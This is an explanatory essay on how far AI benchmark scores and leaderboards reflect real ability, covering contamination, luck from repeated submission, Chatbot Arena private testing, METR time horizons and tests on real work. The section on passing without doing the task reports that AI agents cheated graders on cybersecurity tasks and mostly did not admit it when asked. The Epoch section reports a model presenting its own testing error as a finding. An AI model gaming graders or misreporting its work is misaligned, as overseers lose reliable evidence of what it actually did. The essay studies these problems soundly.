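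Contamination does not necessarily make forecasts of record scores less accurate, because most questions resolve on the published score, however the model achieved it. Forecasters should therefore allow for contamination, and anyone using their forecasts to judge AI's abilities should subtract its effect. This could matter for the unresolved Metaculus question about few-shot performance on SuperGLUE. If someone runs the test now, the model will probably have seen many of the COPA and WSC questions in training. The result could still count as few-shot, since nobody fine-tuned the model on those tasks.

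## How scores are raised without more ability

Contamination can be unintentional, but developers also raise scores on purpose, sometimes with methods that add little or nothing to the ability a benchmark is supposed to measure. They have a strong incentive to do so. In 2025, people were judging billions of dollars of investment by a single leaderboard, according to *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025).

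Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes its usual form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A benchmark score depends on ability, but also on other factors, such as luck and how well a system fits the test's format. If nobody is trying to raise the score, these other factors may differ little between systems. Once the score matters, teams work on whatever raises it with the least effort.

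The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but have driven progress anyway. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

### Which methods are legitimate

The table runs roughly from the most legitimate practice to the most misleading:

| Practice | Why the score rises |
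|---|---|
| Combining several models (an ensemble) | Their mistakes partly cancel out |
| Using more computation per question | The system can try the question several times |
| Tuning to one test's quirks | The system fits that test's format and data |
| Submitting many times | Some versions get lucky |
| Publishing only the best results | Readers never see the others |
| Satisfying the grader without doing the task | The scoring program accepts a result that it should reject |

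Ensembles and extra computation produce better answers. Suppose a model gets each yes-or-no question right 70% of the time, and its attempts are independent. A majority vote over five attempts is right 84% of the time, and anyone who runs the model five times gets this benefit. Comparing that score with a rival's is unfair only if the rival had one attempt. If the tester instead counts a question as correct whenever any of the five attempts is right, the score is 99.8%. That score is much less useful, because someone without the answer key can't tell which attempt to trust.

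*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) points out that complicated systems can also hold a record for a long time and draw attention away from simpler ones. It cites a proposal to report a model's size, speed and energy use along with its accuracy.

Tuning to a test's quirks is harder to judge. Teams working on GLUE collected "standard GLUE tricks", such as training on a large set of sentence pairs before the small RTE task, which probably teaches a model something about how sentences relate. Other quirks have nothing to do with language. In GLUE's version of the pronoun task, sentences from the training set often reappeared in the development set with the opposite answer, so a system that memorized the training set could score far below chance. Wang and colleagues removed these repeats when they built SuperGLUE. Teams that know about such quirks have an advantage, and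 a new method that can't use the accumulated tricks may look worse than it is.

### The best of 20

Repeated submission can raise a score by luck alone. SuperGLUE's COPA task has 500 test items. Suppose a team has 20 versions of a system, each of which would get 90% of all such questions right. The standard error of one version's score is

√(0.9 × 0.1/500) = 0.0134, or 1.34 points.

If the scores are independent and roughly normally distributed, the highest of 20 will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true value. That is 2.5 points, so the team can expect a best score of 92.5:

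| Versions submitted | Standard errors above the true score | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 90.8% |
| 6 | 1.27 | 91.7% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 92.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 93.4% |

The winning version is no better than the others, and would average 90% on 500 new questions. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because versions of one system tend to get the same questions wrong. If the scores of every pair of versions have a correlation of 0.75, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − 0.75), or one half. If some versions really are better, picking the highest score helps to find them. A team can avoid the bias by choosing a version on the development set and submitting only that one.

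A record has this bias even if every team submits only once, because it is the best of many scores. Twenty teams with equally good systems would give the same 2.5-point gain as one team with 20 versions. A question with a threshold of 92% could then resolve yes even though no system's true score was above 90%.

Someone who deliberately exploits the feedback can raise a score much further. Dehghani and colleagues mention a theoretical attack that works even for a program with no ability at the task. On a test with two options per question, the program submits random answers and reverses all of them if the score is below 50%. It repeats this many times, then takes the majority vote of its answer sheets on each question. On 500 questions, this would get about 64% after 100 submissions and 79% after 500.

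### SuperGLUE's defences

SuperGLUE hides its answers and limits each user to two submissions a day and six a month, so such an attack would be very slow. One user would need 17 months to make 100 submissions. But submitting six equally good versions and keeping the best score would still add an expected 1.7 points on COPA through luck. Because COPA is one of eight equally weighted tasks, that adds 0.2 points to the overall score, more than twice the single DeBERTa model's lead over the human baseline. That lead could therefore be due to luck, though this calculation isn't evidence that it was.

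Wang and colleagues also banned some less obvious shortcuts. Teams may not use the test questions while developing a system, even without the answers. They may not use the dictionary data used to derive the answers to WiC, the word-sense task. A system may not share information between test items. For example, if two items ask whether the same pronoun refers to two different nouns, a yes to one usually means a no to the other.

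Otherwise the rules allow any method and any other data, public or private, including ensembles and most task-specific tricks. Teams upload answers instead of the system itself, so the organizers can't run it on new questions or check how it produced the answers. For the Natural Questions benchmark, teams submit a container, a package with everything needed to run the program. Google also limits official attempts to prevent what its *User FAQ* calls "Hill Climb", improving a system by repeatedly checking it against the test.

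SuperGLUE's limit applies to each user, so a team of five could make 30 submissions a month if each member had an account. Something similar happened in a contest on ImageNet photographs, which allowed two submissions a week. ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, when the limit would have allowed about 47. The team made more than 40 of those submissions in five days in March 2015.

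### New photographs for old classifiers

By 2019 researchers had been testing image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade. If they had gradually fitted their systems to those photographs, scores should fall on new photographs, and the newest systems' scores should fall most.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new ImageNet test set. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals, hired workers through the same website and gave them the original instructions. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, with two of the researchers replacing the original student labellers.

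Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 new ImageNet photographs, chance would explain only about one point. But the ranking hardly changed, and the better systems lost less:

| Test and system | Original photographs | New photographs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, best system | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
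| CIFAR-10, best system | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, a much weaker system | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |

On ImageNet, systems that scored one point higher on the old photographs scored about 1.1 points higher on the new ones. That gain would have been less than one point if researchers had merely been fitting their systems to the old test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest new photographs, scores returned almost exactly to their original level.

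This is good evidence that years of reuse did not produce false progress on these two tests, but it may not apply to every benchmark. Dehghani and colleagues cite research showing that having many categories makes overfitting harder. ImageNet has 1,000, while most SuperGLUE tasks have two possible answers and some have only a few hundred test items. But CIFAR-10 has only ten categories and showed no sign of false progress either, and a study of classification contests on the website Kaggle found no significant overfitting.

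The result is less reassuring for people who use a threshold than for people who compare systems. The best system in 2019 scored above 80% on the old photographs but almost eight points below 80% on the new ones, although both sets came from nearly the same procedure. The way the organizers happened to select pictures affected scores about as much as several years of research did.

### Choosing the tasks

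Rankings depend heavily on which tasks are included. Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE's eight tasks and averaged them over every possible subset of tasks. The 70 subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top-three rankings.

Some of this must be noise, because many of the 55 models were variations on the same design, and models with nearly equal scores change places easily. But the choice of tasks can also consistently favour one kind of system. Nearly all of GLUE's tasks involve comparing two pieces of text, which suits transformers because they can relate every word in one text to every word in the other. Dehghani and colleagues think that other, equally sensible tasks might have encouraged researchers to develop different designs.

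Testing on more tasks helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared methods for learning control tasks. Subsets of 10 to 15 tasks, about as many as earlier studies had used, gave a different winner from the full set 20% to 25% of the time. A moderate random search was enough to find subsets that favoured different methods.

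A fixed benchmark such as SuperGLUE at least stops each team from choosing its own tasks. Without an agreed set, researchers can test on many tasks and report only those that went well. If a developer compares its system with an equally good one on ten unrelated benchmarks, there is about a 22% chance that its system will be ahead on at least one by a margin that looks statistically significant. Atari researchers can choose which summary statistics to report as well as which games.

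### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard Willison described, has no answer key. Users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A model with a 50-point lead over another wins about 57% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%.

Singh and colleagues examined 2 million of these comparisons and found that a few companies had privately tested many unreleased versions of their models. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google had 10 in the first three months of that year. Companies did not have to publish every version's score. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta made one model public, which ranked second.

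To see how much luck affected scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says the identical copies' scores were consistent with each other because their margins of error overlapped. It also says its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use it. It estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this gain would disappear as new votes came in.

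They also objected to a simulation in the paper because the researchers had chosen the spread between versions themselves. The paper reports the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 50 points for 20 versions in one place and about 100 points for ten in another.

The same arithmetic as for COPA gives a rough check. The 95% margins for the identical copies were about 22 points either way, so the standard error was about 11. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would score about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high. If the model later received as many new votes as it already had, and all votes counted equally, about 11 points of that excess would remain. Luck therefore probably gives a modest advantage, although it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

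A company that privately tests 27 versions can also find the one whose style voters like best, and new votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies are learning what Arena voters like rather than making better models. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard isn't a substitute for the Arena, since it has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge.

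Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and cap the number of private versions a developer could test at once, for example at three. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena instead planned to label the model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes.

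### Passing without doing the task

An AI agent may raise its score by getting the grader to accept its work without doing what the task was meant to test. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating, although the developer may not have wanted it. A SuperGLUE system could not do this, but an agent can because it works with files, programs and sometimes the internet.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five leading models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

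*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Telling the models not to cheat, with explicit rules and penalties, reduced the share of attempts with cheating from 33% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions.

Earlier audits had found far less cheating. The American standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of its records from Cybench, the cybersecurity benchmark used in the forecasts for 2025. That figure isn't directly comparable, because it covers all the records, not just the successful ones, and the models and tasks differed. But the difference does mean that a cheating rate measured on one benchmark, or on last year's models, is a poor guide to the rate on other benchmarks or newer models.

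Cheating may be becoming less of a problem. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December 2026 report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Checking older scores for cheating would require reviewing the records of what the models did.

### Independent testing

Developers choose the software, instructions and number of attempts used to produce the scores they publish, and often explain little about these choices. In one week of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the highest published scores for agentic programming, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, doubts that the scores were comparable.

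Some scores can't be checked. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5, which scored 73.1% on an internal OpenAI programming test. OpenAI did not disclose what the test contained or give results for other companies' models. Anthropic and the programming-software company Cursor have also published scores from their own tests.

An outside tester can run every model with the same software and publish all the results. This can change scores a lot: GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, but 62.7% with standard software. The lower score is fairer for comparing models, but it isn't necessarily more accurate, because standard software may suit some models badly. The higher score may be closer to what a developer can achieve with effort.

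Errors in a benchmark can distort scores even when independent testers run the models. The talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* reports that correcting the errors in SWE-bench Verified changes about 24% of the leaderboard's rankings. NIST advises evaluators to make sure the tasks and scoring match what they want to measure and are hard for models to game. Ganhotra would add an audit trail to every leaderboard, showing how people reviewed the tasks, any unstated requirements in the tests, and how models score on any cleaner part of the benchmark.

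A forecasting question that accepts any published score will usually resolve earlier than one that requires a named tester, a fixed number of attempts and a check of the records for cheating. The stricter question measures ability better, but it may never resolve if the tester stops running the benchmark.

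## What a passed threshold shows about ability outside the test

A model can reach a threshold on new questions with a correct answer key and still lack the ability that people associate with the test. The GLUE in SuperGLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation, but the benchmark scores a system on eight tasks, all in English. Psychologists have the same difficulty with personality tests, because nobody can observe a personality directly. They use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what its designers want to measure.

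### Can eight tasks stand for language?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no finite set of tasks can measure general ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. It has rooms for carrots and for things you find on a wall, but a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues think adding tasks to a benchmark wouldn't make it a measure of general ability, just as adding rooms wouldn't let the museum hold everything.

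Raji and colleagues also object to how researchers chose the tasks in GLUE and SuperGLUE. The researchers relied on colleagues' suggestions and filtered them largely for practical reasons, such as licensing and how much room systems had to improve. They did not use a theory of language to list the skills that understanding requires and test each one. Raji and colleagues point out that GLUE's tasks leave out pragmatics, which includes what speakers imply without saying it.

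The tasks also mix knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. The BoolQ question about Barq's root beer, for example, requires knowing which companies are rivals. Grammar applies across texts, but a system with information about soft drinks may have none about tax law.

A high ImageNet score is weaker evidence about a system's performance in India than in America. About 45% of the pictures in the 2011 version of ImageNet came from the United States, and only about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that Hindi searches for "wedding" or "spice" would have produced very different pictures.

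Raji and colleagues object to claims such as Microsoft's that DeBERTa's SuperGLUE score was a milestone toward general AI, though the model's developers also wrote that it did not understand language at a human level. They don't want to abolish benchmarks, and they trace the method to speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, where the tests closely resembled the work the systems were meant to do.

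No benchmark score can establish general ability, but an incomplete sample of tasks can still be informative. Opinion polls are informative without including everyone because pollsters draw people at random from a known population. Nobody has a list of all language tasks to draw from, so researchers have to judge whether a benchmark is representative by comparing its scores with results elsewhere.

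### Scores that rise together

A benchmark can track progress without covering everything if models that do well on it also do well on most others, and there is good evidence that they do. The study that predicted a new model's missing scores from five known ones had a median error of under five points, which would be impossible if scores on different benchmarks were unrelated.

But a correlation doesn't always reflect a shared ability. Schoolchildren with bigger feet read better, for example, because they tend to be older and have had more schooling. Similarly, Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used a standard statistical method and found one dominant factor behind a large set of scores for open models. The factor looked like a general ability but seemed mostly to reflect the models' size.

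Kearns then built a model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, with some measurement error, and the dominant factor disappeared. For benchmarks left out of the fit, the new model also predicted scores more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

For forecasting, it may be enough that scores on different tests rise for the same reason. As long as developers improve models mainly by making them bigger, a rise on one test is a fair sign of a rise on others. The link weakens when developers train for particular skills. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. Both fields suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers, so Epoch AI warns that progress on other skills may not have accelerated as much.

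Even a reliable ranking would not show how much better one model is than another. A rise from 80% to 90% may make a model useful for a new kind of work or change almost nothing, depending on which questions it used to get wrong. How useful a given score is also depends on the task. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that 80% accuracy might be enough for identifying irises, but that someone about to eat a wild mushroom would want at least 99%.

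### How well benchmarks define what they measure

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched by keyword through the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. An AI model helped narrow the results, and 29 experts then made the final selection and answered a fixed set of questions about each benchmark.

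| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defining the ability to be measured | 78.2% |
| Giving evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Comparing the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Comparing the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Choosing at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Using statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Using complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

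Nearly half of the definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning, so two tests of it may measure different things. The percentages are approximate, because when two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

About 39% of the benchmarks took at least some of their items from whatever data was easy to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, an American mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a high score wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

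Some tests also measure an extra skill by accident. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, and a model that knows the answer but gets the format wrong loses the point. If the next version has learned the format, its score can jump with no improvement in the ability under test, and a forecaster who extends the trend will overestimate future gains.

### Changing the wording

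Researchers can test whether a language score depends on superficial clues by removing those clues from the test. In a sentence like "the lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can link "they" to the lions because "lion" and "predator" often occur together. To avoid such clues in WinoGrande, a test published in 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues used an algorithm to discard problems that a simple program could solve from word associations. The best model, a version of RoBERTa, got 79.1% right on WinoGrande, compared with 94.0% for people. After training on WinoGrande, the same kind of model got 90.1% on an older set of pronoun problems.

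The gap of about 11 points suggests that scores on the older problems overstated what models could do. The discarded problems may also have been easier in other ways, so the gap does not measure exactly how much shallow clues helped.

Adding irrelevant details to a problem can lower a model's score more than changing the numbers. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues rewrote school mathematics problems from GSM8k. Changing only the numbers lowered every model's score. They then added irrelevant remarks, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total. Scores fell by up to 65 points, though by less than 20 for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

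Leading models now seem much less fragile. Occasional unrelated mistakes would explain most of the top models' inconsistency on the groups of similar questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). A model that depended on a particular wording would more often get some versions of a question right and others wrong. These questions are easy, however, and a model may still be sensitive to wording on harder ones.

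Rewording tests also share a limit with the benchmarks they check, since both consist of short questions with definite answers, unlike most paid work.

### Tests on real work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported how well AI models did Epoch AI's own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the test as 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, given to six models. For each task, graders had a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

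The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. In November Hong published results for their successors:

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average on Epoch AI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 174 | 65% |

The two newest models nearly tied on the index but differed by 17 points when people graded their work. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's new model gained about five points on the index but none on the graded tasks, while Anthropic's gained eight on the index and 17 on the tasks.

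Eleven tasks is a small sample. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difference would have a standard error of about 6 points. A gap of 17 points would then be unlikely to come from chance alone. But it could depend on the kind of work Epoch AI does, and a law firm or an architect's office might find a different gap.

Ordinary benchmarks rarely catch mistakes of this kind. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. In the later round, models relied on their first attempts and often preferred their own work to better work by people.

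A score of 82% is also further from automation than it sounds. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the arithmetic helps explain why Hong and colleagues say that every one of the tasks that averaged 65% would have been sent back for revision. Epoch AI has removed one task, making a basic chart, from the test and now partly automates it, because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try.

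Freelance projects give a broader sample of paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete online projects from start to finish, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. AI is therefore quickly getting better at real work, although models still fail most of the projects.

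The rate of improvement depends heavily on one model. Fable 5 scored 16.1%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Extrapolating the best score in log-odds gives a 50% success rate in early 2027, or at the end of 2027 if Fable 5 is excluded.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses test performance in human working time, a unit that people can interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it with a set of software and reasoning tasks. The time human experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model could do it. Models available then almost always completed tasks that took people less than four minutes, but rarely completed those that took more than four hours.

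*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the calculation in three steps. Researchers time human experts on each task, estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which that chance is 50%. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, H is the model's time horizon, and k sets how fast success falls with length. Suppose H is five hours and k is 0.86:

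| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 36% |
| 40 hours | 14% |

If a user needs an 80% success rate, the relevant figure in this example is one hour, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with five hours of work.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows how fast time horizons have grown. In January 2026 the record was about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra allowed for faster progress and forecast 24 hours, with an 80% chance of less than about 40. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

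The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the earlier rate. The interval is so wide because METR had too few tasks that the newest models could not do. METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, but in February described even the larger one as nearly saturated.

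### How far to trust the time horizon

When a test has few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis affect the result more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered its horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. A forecasting question with a threshold of 10 hours could have resolved yes before the correction and no after it.

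The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded at a task, and it estimates a time for tasks that nobody completed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

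The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is expected, because making every human time too long by the same factor lengthens every horizon by that factor and leaves the ratios between models the same. The date of a particular threshold is less certain. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by about eight months at one doubling every six or seven months. An error that grew with task length could also change the doubling time. This could happen if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

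Each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not add the same difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon with a fairly small improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, took much more. This may explain part of the rapid early growth in time horizons.

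The most important limitation is that METR's tasks come mainly from software and research. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large fraction of knowledge workers. A horizon of 12 hours on programming tasks is not good evidence for that, since much office work can't be checked automatically and depends on knowing colleagues, customers and earlier decisions.

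METR addressed some of these problems in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

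This is the clearest sign that success at checkable tasks does not carry over fully to other work. But the gap may not be permanent. The Remote Labor Index includes plenty of work without a single right answer, such as graphic design, and the best score on it rose more than sixfold in nine months.

### Trials of people working with AI

Most people use AI to help with their work instead of handing it over entirely. A controlled trial can measure how much AI helps. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, as *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and even afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

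At the time, the best models had time horizons of around an hour on METR's tasks. A forecaster who took that to mean AI would help these programmers would have been wrong. The programmers already knew their projects thoroughly, which left AI less to add, and they had to meet standards of style and documentation that automatic tests don't check. Beginners, or people working with unfamiliar code, might have saved time with the same tools.

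The tools have changed so much that the result is now historical. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer models, many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Some withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, which would make AI's benefit look too small. In February 2026 METR announced that it would change the trial's design.

A later pilot avoided the problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of working time to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

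This is direct evidence that a better model helped people get more done. But it compares two models, so it can't show how either compares with using no AI. Anyone can also measure the task's result with a clock, and AI does best at that kind of work. The 1.8 figure might be much smaller for planning a research project or writing up its results.

### Better forecasting questions and their cost

Forecasters can get closer to real ability than a benchmark threshold does, but they have to accept higher costs and less certain resolution:

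| Basis of the question | Main advantage | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Cheap, fast and public | May not reflect other abilities |
| Time horizon | No fixed ceiling, and a unit people understand | Wide intervals, revisions, expensive human timings |
| Real projects graded by people | Close to what clients pay for | Slow grading that involves judgment |
| Controlled trial | Measures help to actual workers | Few participants, and models soon go out of date |

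Measuring the time horizon gets more expensive as models improve. If METR wanted three people to attempt a 40-hour task, it would need 120 hours of expert work. At $100 an hour, that is $12,000 for one task and $600,000 for fifty. Each doubling of the horizon doubles the cost. METR could estimate the times instead, but the results would be less reliable.

A question about the time horizon should name the version of the task set, the success rate and the date for reading the figure. It also needs a rule for models that METR has not tested. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that results may appear some time after a model's release, and that METR may skip some models entirely. Because the intervals are wide, a forecast of the doubling time over two years would be more informative than a bet on whether one model passes 24 hours.

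Real projects are probably the best basis for most questions about AI's effect on work. For example, a forecaster could ask what the best success rate on the Remote Labor Index will be at the end of 2027. The current score leaves plenty of room to rise, and a completed project is easier to interpret than a point on SuperGLUE. The organizers would have to keep paying people to grade the results. AI graders would be cheaper, but models that prefer their own work to better human work would be poor graders.

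Epoch AI's test could also work if Epoch AI regularly publishes scores on a fixed set of tasks. Removing tasks once AI can do them helps show what remains difficult, but it makes the average score fall as models improve. Epoch AI has argued that more people should test AI on their own regular work. Results from fifty organizations would be much more representative than results from one, but forecasters would need the organizations to grade the work the same way.

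Trials are best kept for a few important questions. METR could turn its pilot into a series by giving each new model to a new group of people, with the same task and eight hours to do it. Forecasters could then predict the next speed-up before the trial began. A group of 40 people would need 320 working hours per round, and eventually the program would be running about as fast as it can, so METR would have to replace the task.
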